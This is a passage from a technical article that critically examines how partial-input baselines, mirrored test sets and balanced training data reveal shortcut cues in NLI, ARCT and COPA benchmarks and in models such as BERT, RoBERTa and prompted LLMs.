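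A RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone scored 70%, and another trained on full pairs scored 91%. The test with rewritten premises used 300 SNLI pairs, 50 for each of the six possible changes from one label to another. One researcher rewrote the premises, and a second relabelled the resulting pairs without knowing the intended labels.

The full RoBERTa model, given both premise and hypothesis, got most of the edited pairs right. A word-based classifier given the same input got only 16% right, so the edits had not just added new giveaway words to the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only score is a reason to suspect that a model ignores the premise, but doesn't prove it.

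Elazar and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. When they paired hypotheses with random premises, models trained on MultiNLI often kept their original answers. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different data. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because, when they checked 50 of its hypotheses with random premises, only 70% of the pairs were neutral. So many SNLI captions are about "a man" or "a woman" that two unrelated captions can seem to describe the same person doing incompatible things.

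Their results also show that the partial-input score poorly predicts what a full model does. On MultiNLI, where full models often kept their answers, partial-input classifiers beat the majority-class score by 20 to 30 points. On three reading comprehension datasets, they beat it by 32 to 71 points, yet full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time when given a passage from another example.

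Inattention to the premise was also easy to correct with training. Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to MultiNLI's training data. T5-large, a language model from Google, then changed 99.7% of its answers, up from 71.5%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Word overlap alone may explain the change, but the model could reach its original accuracy without ignoring the premise.

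Claims about what partial-input classifiers show have become narrower. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find flaws in NLI data, took an above-chance score from such a classifier as a hint that models learn to exploit cues in the data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies similar tests to models that judge where AI agents went wrong, claims only that such a score reveals a cue in the data.

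### Why a low score does not show that a dataset is clean

A cue can also depend on both sentences at once, and then no partial-input test will find it. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each sentence of SNLI pairs. The premise gets A, C or E, the hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the combination determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
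| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither sentence alone indicates the label. A classifier that sees both sentences can look up the label from their code words and score 100% without understanding either one.

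Negation could work in the same way. A dataset could have "not" equally often under every label, in both premises and hypotheses, but with contradictions usually having it in exactly one of the two sentences. Neither word counts from the hypotheses nor a hypothesis-only classifier would detect this pattern. A model that sees both sentences could still do well by checking whether only one of them contains "not".

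Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for BERT with the whole premise. The gain equals 15% of the hypothesis-only classifier's errors. In one of those errors, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". BERT predicted "entailment" from the hypothesis alone but correctly predicted "contradiction" when "camera" was added, probably because children near cameras in SNLI's captions tend to be smiling. A person given only the hypothesis and the word "camera" would have no grounds for that answer.

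The *SEA-NLI* results call for the same caution. Chomphooyod and colleagues report that two versions of Google's Gemma model scored between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33% expected from guessing, and take this as evidence that the data are robust against simple artifacts. But they appear to have prompted these models rather than trained them on the hypotheses, so the models could not learn the dataset's cues. The scores are also F1 scores, which combine how many of a label's examples a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. On three equally common labels, a model that always answered "neutral", a sensible reply when there is no premise, would be right 33% of the time but have an average F1 score of about 17%.

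Word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, a cue that requires both sentences, remained in the main part of the dataset. The researchers scored 54% by ranking each premise's three hypotheses by how many words they shared with it, then labelling the highest "entailment", the middle one "contradiction" and the lowest "neutral".

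## The argument comprehension test: near-human accuracy that fell to chance

Niven and Kao used word counts, partial inputs and a balanced test set to examine BERT on a single dataset, ARCT, where a model chooses between two candidate warrants for an argument. BERT's best score on the ordinary test was 77%, about three points below the human average. On the balanced test it scored close to 50%, which is chance, and they concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The fall to chance is reliable, but whether the conclusion follows depends on how they built the balanced test and what they trained BERT on.

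### One reason, two opposite claims

Niven and Kao illustrate the task with an item that runs roughly as follows:

- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: People are free not to use Google.
- Correct warrant: Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- Alternative warrant: All other search engines redirect to Google.

If other search engines are independent, people who avoid Google have somewhere else to go, and their freedom to choose counts against calling Google a harmful monopoly. If every other engine sends them back to Google, that freedom is worth nothing, and Google is a harmful monopoly after all. The reason is true either way, but its role changes. With the correct warrant the argument reads "people are free not to use Google, *and since* other engines don't redirect to it ...", and with the alternative it reads "*but since* they all do ...". In symbols, where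 *R* is the reason, *C* the claim, *W* the warrant and *A* the alternative:

*R* ∧ *W* → *C*  and  *R* ∧ *A* → ¬*C*

Benjamin Heinzerling, in his commentary for The Gradient, thinks the example a bit unfortunate, because "redirect to" has to mean something like "use search results provided by".

The alternative supports the opposite claim because Habernal and colleagues had workers write it for that purpose. The researchers picked 188 debates with yes-or-no questions as titles and wrote two opposing claims for each. Workers marked which claim a comment supported, picked out the comment's reasons and rewrote them as short statements. Workers also judged which claim each reason made more plausible, and the researchers kept only the 1,955 reasons judged to favor the commenter's own claim.

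The researchers call the next step, writing the alternative warrants, the trickiest. One commenter had argued that declawing cats should be illegal because they need their claws for defence. Someone could accept this reason and still want declawing to be legal, on the assumption that "most house cats don't face enemies". Workers wrote 5,342 such warrants. The researchers dropped those that other workers could not match to the right reason, along with the least logical of the rest. Reversing the warrant about cats to fit the original claim gave "most house cats face enemies". Finally, workers checked that only one of the two warrants fitted each argument. The 1,210 training items came from debates from 2011 to 2015, the 316 validation items from 2016, and the 444 test items from 2017.

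In the cat example, the "not" is in the wrong warrant, but the negation was usually in the correct one. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) explain why in *SemEval-2018 Task 12*, their report on a competition they ran with the dataset. The alternative warrant came first, often as a plain assertion, and the worker who had to reverse it simply negated it. In the 32 test items that all 21 competing systems got right, the correct warrant contained a negation. Among the hardest items, including 13 that no system solved, the researchers found the negation in the wrong warrant. One of these hard items has the same claim and reason as the Google example. Its correct warrant is "they can opt-out from being indexed by their search engine", and the wrong one has "cannot".

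### BERT's best run and its typical run

For a human baseline, Habernal and colleagues had 173 people answer ten questions each, drawn from 100 of the test items. They averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. The 79.8% figure covers everyone who took part, although Niven and Kao call it the "untrained" baseline. Scores rose with training, so people with none must have averaged a little less.

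BERT scores the two warrants separately, each together with the reason and claim. If the scores are *z*₀ and *z*₁, the softmax function gives the probability of the second warrant as

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(*z*₀ − *z*₁))

Niven and Kao trained each model 20 times with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the training examples. For comparison, they used two simpler models: a bag of vectors, which represents a text by its words but ignores their order, and a BiLSTM, a network that reads the words in both directions.

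| Model | Mean | Median | Best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT Large | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| BERT Base | 62.3% | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| Bag of vectors | 56.4% | 56.9% | 59.5% |
| BiLSTM | 55.2% | 55.2% | 59.2% |

BERT Large failed to train in five of the 20 runs and scored near chance, a known problem when it is trained on so few examples. Its mean over the other 15 runs is 71.6%. Niven and Kao therefore consider the median a better measure of its usual performance.

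By that measure, BERT was about nine points below the human average and no better than GIST, which won the 2018 competition with 71.2%. The near-human 77% came from one of 20 runs, and choosing a run by its test score overstates the model's accuracy, because part of the difference between runs is luck. Niven and Kao still focus on the 77% because it most needs explaining.

The exact figures also changed when Niven and Kao (2019) fixed a bug in how they set the random seeds and ran the models again, as they report in *Probing Neural Network Understanding of Natural Language Arguments*, the page that accompanies their code. BERT Large's median accuracy fell to 69.0%, while its best run rose to 77.5%. BERT Base's best run rose from 68.5% to 72.5%, so a gap of four points between two best runs can come from chance alone.

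### How much "not" can explain

A model that scores each warrant separately can still use a cue. Suppose BERT had learned to add a fixed amount, *δ*, to the score of any warrant with "not". If both warrants contain the word, or neither does, this doesn't affect the choice. If exactly one does, the odds in favour of that warrant are multiplied by e^*δ*. Niven and Kao count these items when they calculate a cue's productivity and coverage. The last column below gives the accuracy of a rule that picks the warrant with "not" when only one has it and guesses otherwise.

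| Items | Productivity of "not" | Coverage | Accuracy of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 52% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57% |

The rule scores ½ + 0.64 × (0.61 − ½), or about 57%, on the whole dataset. On the test items it scores ½ + 0.77 × (0.52 − ½), or about 52%, barely better than guessing. "Not" is a good cue in training, but it can't explain BERT's 77% accuracy on the test.

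A model that always followed "not" could reach at most 63% accuracy, by getting 52% of the items the cue covers right and all of the other 23% of items. To reach 77% in its best run, BERT must have correctly rejected the warrant with "not" in at least about 60 of the roughly 164 test items where that warrant was wrong. This fits Niven and Kao's finding that BERT relied on "not" less than the bag of vectors and the BiLSTM did.

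Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, tested BERT's use of "not" another way, by comparing its accuracy on items with and without the word. BERT was about one point less accurate on items with "not". By their criterion, a model exploits a cue if it is more accurate where the cue is present, so BERT would not count as exploiting "not". But following "not" brings almost no gain in accuracy on these test items, so a model could rely heavily on the word without the comparison showing it.

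It is less clear what the other cues were. Niven and Kao mention common words such as "is", "do" and "are", which were less productive overall than "not", and highly productive phrases such as "will not" and "cannot". They give no figures for any of these and did not look for patterns longer than two words. Habernal and colleagues had found a different kind of cue. The correct warrant sometimes read a little less smoothly than the alternative, because workers made it by rewriting the alternative. A simple language model that picked the less probable warrant of each pair, without seeing the reason or claim, got 61.7% of the validation items right. It got only 50.0% of the test items right, so this cue doesn't explain BERT's score either.

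### Taking the argument away

Counting had identified only part of what BERT might be using, so Niven and Kao trained new models on partial inputs: the warrants alone, the reason and warrants, and the claim and warrants. In their view, each version breaks the task because there is no longer a complete argument for a warrant to fit.

| Input to BERT Large | Mean | Median | Best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
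| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

The score from warrants alone is the most informative. Nobody can judge whether redirects from other search engines to Google are relevant to an argument they haven't seen, yet BERT chose correctly in 71% of cases at best and typically in 67.5%. The warrants alone are therefore enough to take a model more than four fifths of the way from chance to BERT's usual score on whole items.

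Niven and Kao conclude that cues explain all of BERT's 77% accuracy. The best run with warrants alone reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best run by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. They add these gains to the 71% to reach 77%.

This sum doesn't work as a proof because it adds up differences between best runs, and the average scores show a different pattern. The mean falls from 65.6% with warrants alone to 60.0% when BERT also gets the reason, and to 53.2% when it gets the claim instead. Extra text can't remove the cues in the warrants, so more runs probably failed to train. The median with claims and warrants was 50.3%, which suggests that about half of those runs learned almost nothing. Comparing best runs avoids that problem, but each is a single lucky result, and the gaps of two and four points are no bigger than the one that appeared when Niven and Kao reran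 BERT Base.

Even with exact figures, the gains may not be additive. The reason and the claim might help with the same items, in which case the sum counts those items twice. The last few points might also come from fitting a warrant to the whole argument, which none of the partial inputs allows. The sum can show that cues would be enough to reach 77%, but not that BERT reached it that way.

Removing the claim also may not make the task impossible, because Habernal and colleagues kept only reasons that pointed to the commenter's claim. A person who reads "Comment sections are just a propaganda device" can guess that the commenter thinks comment sections have failed, and then choose "propaganda is not the grease of the democratic wheels" over the version without "not". Some of the 75% accuracy from reasons and warrants could come from this kind of reasoning, although the low average for those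 runs gives little evidence of it.

Huang and Zhu also ran a more direct check. They trained BERT on whole items and removed the claim and reason only at test time, rather than training a new model on warrants. BERT's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.8%. The lower figure is hard to interpret exactly because the input was unfamiliar to the model, but a model that depended heavily on the argument should have lost more. RoBERTa did, falling from 77.3% to 65.0%. An explanation based on the warrants alone therefore fits BERT better than RoBERTa.

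### The mirrored test set

ARCT's design makes it possible to balance the warrant cues exactly. Because the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim, one can negate the claim, keep the reason and both warrants, and switch which warrant counts as correct. The Google item gives this copy:

- Claim: Google is a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: People are free not to use Google.
- Warrant: All other search engines redirect to Google.
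- Alternative warrant: Other search engines do not redirect to Google.

When a test set includes every item and a copy with the claim negated, each word appears equally often in correct and incorrect warrants. Habernal and colleagues suggested such a test in their competition report, a year before Niven and Kao built one. Each debate in the dataset had two opposing claims, so most of the negated claims already existed. A native English speaker wrote the rest.

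A model that ignores the claim gets exactly 50% on this set, unless its scores for the two warrants tie. It scores each warrant using only the reason and the warrant, which are the same in an item and its copy, so it chooses the same warrant both times. That warrant is right for one of the two claims and wrong for the other. The model gets one item right in every pair, no matter which cues it uses or how well it did on the original test. The same is true of a model that processes the claim but never changes its choice when the claim is negated.

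The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can score 50% without ignoring the claim. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the model gets both items right, and *w* the number in which it gets both wrong. It gets one right in each of the other *n* − *b* − *w* pairs, so

accuracy = (2*b* + *n* − *b* − *w*) / 2*n* = ½ + (*b* − *w*) / 2*n*

A score of 50% means only that *b* equals *w*. Both are zero if the model never changes its choice, but both could be large if the model often switched warrants when the claim changed and was wrong as often as right.

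BERT Large averaged 50.4% on the mirrored test, with a median of 50.5% and a best run of 53.3%. Across the 444 pairs, the best run got both items right in about 29 more pairs than it got both wrong, compared with about four more for the average run. The rerun gave similar results, with a mean of 50.9% and a best run of 53.9%. BERT given only the warrants never scored above 50.2%. It should have scored exactly 50% according to the proof, but a tie or a slight difference in wording between an item and its copy could produce the excess of about two items in 888.

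Niven and Kao report accuracies but not *b* and *w*, so their paper doesn't show how often BERT changed its answer. But they published every model's individual predictions with their code, so anyone could count the pairs.

### What BERT trained on

As first published, the paper incorrectly says, both in its text and in the heading of its results table, that these models were trained from scratch on mirrored training and validation data. Niven and Kao explain in an erratum on the page with their code that the training data had the original claims, plus a copy of the items with the warrants swapped. Only the validation and test sets contained negated claims.

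During training, BERT never saw the same reason and warrants with the opposite claim, so training did little to make it use the claim. Its fall to chance therefore reflects the decision rule it learned from the original claims, and doesn't show what it could learn from balanced data. If BERT had trained on mirrored items and still scored 50%, it would have failed to learn the task from data in which the warrants' cues were useless.

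The erratum describes swapping the warrants as important for breaking cues that involve claims and warrants, but it is hard to see how a change of order would do that. Habernal and colleagues had done something similar in their first experiments, repeating each training item with the two warrants in the other order and adjusting the label to match. If Niven and Kao did the same, the copies gave BERT no new information. BERT scores each warrant separately, so changing the order leaves both scores and the loss unchanged, and "not" remains as good a cue as before.

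Habernal and colleagues had also tried the experiment that the paper appeared to describe, adding items with opposite claims to the training data. Their models, which were much weaker than BERT, did no better than chance. They attributed this to the models' failure to detect the negation, which was almost the only difference between the two claims.

The mirrored set has a second problem, which the erratum mentions without details. It balances individual words in the warrants, but not combinations of words across the claim and the warrant. In the Google example, the claim with "not" goes with the warrant that has "don't", and the claim without "not" goes with the warrant that has no negation. A model could get both items right by matching negation with negation, without using any information about search engines. If enough items follow this pattern, a model could score above 50% on the mirrored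 set without doing the task. Niven and Kao promised a further paper on cues of this kind.

Niven and Kao also tested models trained and validated on the original data. All of them scored below chance on the new items, which Niven and Kao attributed to overfitting to the original cues. That explanation works if they scored the models only on the negated copies, because a model that ignores the claim and gets 71% of the originals right must get 71% of the copies wrong. On the full mirrored set, such a model would score 50%. A lower score would mean that the model's choices did change with the claim, but more often in the wrong direction than in the right one.

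### Did BERT learn "nothing"?

There is a good case for accepting Niven and Kao's conclusion. The two warrants in an ARCT item are about the same subject and differ mainly in which claim they support, so choosing between them without considering the claim does not show comprehension of the argument. Anyone who understood the Google argument would change warrants when the claim changed. Niven and Kao add that we should expect a poor score, because the items require knowledge that BERT had no obvious way to get from 1,210 examples, such as how consumer choice bears on whether a company is a monopoly.

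The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that negating the claim did not move BERT's choices towards the right warrant much more often than towards the wrong one. This doesn't show that BERT learned "nothing". A reader who skipped the claim, worked out from the reason which side the commenter was on, and picked the warrant that completed the argument could do very well on the original items and would still get exactly 50% on the mirrored test. BERT was probably not such a reader, given how well it did on the warrants alone, but the evidence for that comes from the partial inputs rather than the mirrored test.

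Niven and Kao's claim that BERT's score is "entirely accounted for" by cues is too strong. They show that something in the warrants predicts the answer and that "not" is a small part of it on the test items, but they don't identify the rest. Some of it may be simple word statistics, and some may be that one warrant is more believable than the other, a difference a model could have learned in pretraining.

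Heinzerling thinks the main findings stand but objects to two of the paper's terms. Niven and Kao call their partial-input tests "probing experiments", but in this field probing usually means training a small classifier on a network's internal representations to find out what information they contain, which the paper doesn't do. They also call the mirrored data "adversarial", a word researchers normally use for examples that mislead a model into a wrong answer. The negated copies by themselves would mislead any model that relied on the warrant cues, but the mirrored test as a whole only makes those cues useless, so "balanced" describes it better.

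Heinzerling also proposes treating new datasets as being in "public beta" at first. During that time, researchers would report how well a model does on the dataset without making claims about the task the dataset is meant to represent. They would also test the dataset by withholding parts of the input, shuffling the words, assigning random labels to some examples, or replacing the nouns and verbs with random ones. If accuracy hardly drops when the words are shuffled, for instance, the model didn't need word order to get its answers.

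## Later models on balanced data

The BERT model that fell to chance on the mirrored ARCT test had trained on items whose cues still predicted the answer. A model might learn more of the task if the cues were useless during training too. Later researchers trained models on such balanced data, first for a test of cause and effect and then for ARCT itself.

### New premises for old answers

In COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, a model reads a premise and two candidate sentences and picks the more likely cause or effect. For the premise "The man broke his toe", the candidate causes are that he dropped a hammer on his foot, which is the correct answer, and that he got a hole in his sock. COPA has 500 training items and 500 test items.

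Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, looked for cues in the training items with the measures that Niven and Kao had defined for ARCT. They found only weak ones. "A" appears in just one of the two candidates in 21.2% of items, and that candidate is correct 57.5% of the time. "The" is slightly more useful, as a cue for the wrong candidate. It appears in just one candidate in 17.0% of items, and that candidate is correct only 38.8% of the time. Choosing the candidate without "the" in those items and guessing in the rest would score about 52%. RoBERTa trained on the candidates without the premise averaged 59.6%, so it must have combined several cues or found others.

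ARCT's method of negating the claim doesn't work for COPA, so five fluent English speakers wrote a new premise for each training item. One original premise is "The stain came out of the shirt", and the candidates are "I bleached the shirt" (correct) and "I patched the shirt". The new premise, "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", makes patching the correct answer. The resulting set, Balanced COPA, has 1,000 items, and every candidate is right once and wrong once. The writers were also instructed to avoid a direct association between the new premise and its correct answer, though "hole" and "patched" seem directly associated in this example.

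The new items are a little harder for people. Voting in groups of three, crowdworkers correctly answered all 100 sampled original items and 97 of 100 items from the balanced set, but they agreed with each other less often on the balanced items. One new item requires the reader to notice that the package in the mail is "someone's" and so should go back to the post office.

The researchers left the 500 test items unchanged, cues included. As in the NLI studies, they divided them into Easy and Hard. The 190 Easy items are those that RoBERTa got right without the premise in all three of its runs. These are average scores over three runs:

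| Model | Training data | All | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Training on balanced data closed BERT's 12-point gap between Easy and Hard items, but mostly by lowering its score on the Easy ones. Its score on the Hard items rose 2.5 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. The balanced set is also twice as large as the original. When trained on only half of it, BERT scored 72.8% on the Hard items, less than a point higher than with the original data.

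BERT's overall score of 74.5% is better evidence that it learned something besides the cues. Nothing in the candidates alone predicted the answer during training, so BERT almost certainly had to relate them to the premise to score that high. This may not have required much causal reasoning. An earlier system had scored 71.4% using statistics on which words tend to occur together in large collections of text, and even BERT's built-in next-sentence predictor, with no training on COPA, got about 65%. RoBERTa's 89.0% is much harder to explain by word association.

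Kavumba and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa, unlike BERT, does not appear to rely on the cues. However, their results suggest that it relied on them a little. RoBERTa scored six points higher on Easy items than on Hard ones after training on the original data, but no higher on Easy items after training on balanced data.

### Why BERT did better here than on ARCT

Kavumba and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with ARCT. Argument comprehension may be harder because it takes world knowledge and several steps of reasoning, while word association helps a lot in COPA. BERT's known insensitivity to negation may also hurt it more on ARCT, where an item and its mirrored copy differ mainly in whether the claim is negated, than on COPA, where the new premises usually describe a different event.

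Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on balanced ones, while Kavumba and colleagues did the reverse. A fair comparison would need BERT's score on ARCT after training on mirrored items. Niven and Kao tried this and report, in a footnote to the updated version of their paper, that such training led to scores above chance. They give no figures and attribute the result to patterns that link the words of the claim to the words of the warrant.

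### RoBERTa on the mirrored arguments

Two years later, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, fine-tuned five newer models on the balanced version of ARCT. These are average accuracies over five runs:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-Large | 81.5% |
| COMET(BART) | 79.0% |
| T5-Large | 74.3% |
| BART-Large | 65.5% |
| GPT2-Medium | 54.0% |

COMET(BART) is BART-Large with extra training on a collection of commonsense facts. BART-Large's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 15 points) that some runs probably failed to train. In *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning with Language Models*, a master's thesis that covers the same experiments, Branco (2021) gives 59.9% as the best earlier result on the balanced data. However, Branco found only two papers that reported results on this version.

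A model that ignores the claim scores 50% on the mirrored test. BERT's best run had scored 53%, while RoBERTa averaged 81.5%. To reach that average, RoBERTa must have got both items right in at least 280 of the 444 pairs, so it often changed its choice when the claim changed, and usually did so correctly.

RoBERTa probably had an advantage in its training data too. Branco and colleagues list 2,420 training items, twice the original number. In their cue counts, each of the most common words in the warrants, including "not", had a productivity of exactly 0.5. Copies that only swap the order of the warrants, like those Niven and Kao added, would not have brought productivity to 0.5. So the models, unlike BERT, very probably trained on mirrored items.

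Branco and colleagues also retrained two of the models with part of each item missing:

| Input | RoBERTa-Large | COMET(BART) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim, reason and warrants | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| Claim and warrants | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Claim and reason | 50.0% | 50.0% |

(RoBERTa's score on whole items is higher here than its average, apparently because it comes from the best run.)

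The scores of 50% were unavoidable, because without the claim an item and its mirrored copy are identical, and without the warrants the model has no options to choose between. Surprisingly, removing the reason lowered RoBERTa's score by less than five points and COMET(BART)'s by only about one. Branco and colleagues see this as a strong sign that the models use shortcuts.

A model's success without the reason is weaker evidence that it relies on wording than it looks, because a person could often do the task without the reason too. The warrants in an item share a reason and differ in which claim they support. Someone who reads that declawing cats should be illegal, and has to choose between "most house cats face enemies" and "most house cats don't face enemies", can pick the first without being told that cats need their claws for defence. A model that does well on claims and warrants alone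 might be using their meaning in this way, or it might have found a pattern in their wording.

Another experiment used TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms to try to change the model's answer. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.6%. Its answers were clearly fragile, but some replacements may also have changed the meaning. Branco relaxed one of the recommended limits on how far a sentence could change, because the stricter limit produced hardly any altered examples.

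Branco and colleagues largely ruled out memorization. They searched RoBERTa and BART's pretraining text for 13-word sequences from the ARCT test items and found none.

### How a cue can survive mirroring

A little algebra shows why mirroring removes the cues in the warrants but leaves a pattern that links claim and warrant. Take the items in which exactly one warrant contains a negation. Let *c* be +1 if the claim is negated and −1 if it isn't. Let *s* be +1 if the correct warrant is the negated one and −1 if it is the other. Mirroring an item reverses the claim and switches the correct warrant, so both values change sign:

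(*c*, *s*) → (−*c*, −*s*)

Across an item and its copy, *s* averages zero, so a "not" in a warrant no longer predicts the correct answer by itself. But the product *cs*, which is +1 when the claim and the correct warrant are both negated or neither is, stays the same, because (−*c*)(−*s*) = *cs*. If the two matched in 80% of the original items, they would still match in 80% of the mirrored set, and a model that chose whichever warrant matched the claim would be just as accurate as before.

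This fits Niven and Kao's explanation for their above-chance scores after mirrored training. In their main experiment, they avoided the problem by training on the original claims, so that such patterns would be distributed differently in training and testing. The algebra suggests that the match would be about as common in both. However, a model trained on the original claims can reduce its loss by using the warrants alone, so it is probably less likely to learn the match.

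The negation match can explain RoBERTa's score only if it picks the right warrant often enough. In 77% of the test items, exactly one of the two warrants contains "not". A model that used the match on those items and guessed on the rest would have to get about 87% of the first group right to reach the 78.5% that RoBERTa scored without being given the reason.

Neither paper reports how often matching gives the right answer, but 87% seems high for matching alone. Some pairs of opposite claims don't differ by a "not", such as the claims that declawing should be legal and that it should be illegal. RoBERTa probably also used other information, perhaps other pairs of opposed words or the content of the sentences. Branco and colleagues searched for remaining cues and found no useful ones, but they counted words only within the warrants, so they couldn't have found a pattern that also involves the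 claim. A more direct test would be to score RoBERTa separately on the items where matching negations gives the wrong answer.

### Too little balancing and too much

Mirroring balances a dataset by adding examples. Deleting examples takes less work, but deleting the contradictions that contain "no" only turns the word into a cue for the other labels. Some dataset builders instead delete the examples that a trained model classifies easily, regardless of which words make them easy.

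Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe the result as an arms race. The first models tested on SWAG, a dataset filtered in this way, scored 59%, and BERT soon reached 86%. On HellaSWAG, the successor to SWAG, scores rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky think larger models keep learning subtler patterns that the filter missed, though part of the gain may be real improvement at the task.

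They use four tiny film reviews to show why it isn't enough to balance single words:

| Review | Label |
| --- | --- |
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word in the four phrases occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could get all four right by learning what "not" does or by memorizing the phrases. A model that had memorized them would call "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would mean adding a "not good" labelled positive and a "very good" labelled negative, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the labels are unpredictable.

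A mirrored pair in ARCT has the same structure. The table shows whether each warrant is the right choice for each claim:

| | Warrant | Alternative warrant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original claim | right | wrong |
| Negated claim | wrong | right |

Balancing every combination of claim and warrant would remove the match between negations, but it would also remove the task itself, because the answer depends entirely on that combination. It is more practical to break the link between negation words and the answer by rewording some of the items, though this approach works only for patterns someone has already thought of. For example, "other search engines do not redirect to Google" could become "other search engines work independently of Google".

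Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that every correlation should be removed. When a text leaves things out, people rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data could not learn them. They accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations, as it seems to have done for BERT on COPA. But they would rather give models more training text with negation and sarcasm, and let them decline to answer when their confidence is low. They would also replace large-scale fine-tuning with prompts that contain few or no examples, because a model that isn't trained on a dataset has much less chance to learn its writers' habits.

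### Prompted models on the original arguments

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted models on 46 argumentation tasks, including the original, unbalanced ARCT. Each model was given the claim, the reason and both warrants, and had to answer "Warrant 1" or "Warrant 2". The scores are macro F1, an average over the two answers that is usually close to accuracy when both are equally common.

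| Model | No examples | Four examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.850 | 0.876 | 0.673 |
| Mistral-22b | 0.652 | 0.779 | 0.753 |

With four examples in the prompt, Llama roughly matched the 90.9% accuracy of people with extensive training in reasoning and scored well above the overall human average of 79.8%. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

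Llama and Qwen did much worse when the prompt told them to think step by step. Much of the drop probably comes from the set-up. Ajjour and colleagues cut off each answer at 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigned a random label if their program could not find a choice. Across all the argument reasoning tasks, Qwen ran out of space before answering in 78% of cases. The share must have been lower on ARCT, where Qwen scored 0.673. Even if every finished answer was correct, that score implies that no more than about 65% of the labels were random. If its finished answers were as accurate as those it gave with four examples, about 54% of the labels were random.

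Llama, by contrast, sometimes failed to put "Output:" before its answer as instructed, and the program used that label to find the choice. The program also checked the first and last words of the response, so if a response began by discussing Warrant 1, the program may have wrongly recorded Warrant 1 as the choice. Ajjour and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is poorly suited to such tasks, but these scores can't establish that.

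The scores without step-by-step reasoning are more informative, because prompting doesn't change a model's weights. A model given no examples in the prompt can't learn from ARCT's training items that "not" tends to mark the correct warrant. Four examples are too few to reveal a cue that is right 65% of the time, and on the test items the warrant with "not" is correct only 52% of the time. So "not", the cue that made ARCT well known, can't explain Llama's score.

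Other explanations are possible. BERT had reached 71% on the original test using only the warrants, and a prompted model might also choose the more believable warrant regardless of the claim. ArgBench has no scores for warrants alone. The models may also have seen the test items during pretraining, since ARCT dates from a 2018 competition. Branco and colleagues searched the pretraining text of RoBERTa and BART, but not that of Llama or Qwen.

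The mirrored test, which ArgBench doesn't include, would help check both possibilities. A model that had memorized the original answer, or that picked the more believable warrant, would choose the same warrant after the claim was negated and score 50%. But the mirrored items have been public since 2019, so newly written arguments with both versions of the claim would be a safer test.

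## Adding or deleting the word and watching the prediction

To find out which words an ordinary model responds to, researchers change a word in an example and compare the model's predictions before and after. Training on balanced data tests something different, which is whether a model can work without the cues.

Adding or deleting a word gives stronger evidence than a correlation because it separates the word from everything that usually comes with it. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" for most hypotheses with "never". The word may be the reason, but many of those hypotheses really are contradictions, and they may also share fewer words with their premises. If someone inserts "never" into a hypothesis and changes nothing else, any change in the prediction must come from the insertion. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalizes this kind of test as a comparison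 between two versions of a text that differ by an intervention on one factor.

Deleting "not" often changes the correct label, so a changed prediction isn't always a mistake. Joshi and colleagues give an exception. The premise is "The woman was happy", and in the hypothesis the woman "angrily" remarks that something "will not work". The contradiction comes from "angrily", so it remains when "not" is deleted, and a model that changed its answer would be relying on the wrong word. Most tests use examples constructed so that the edit is meant to leave the correct label unchanged.

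### A true clause that contains "not"

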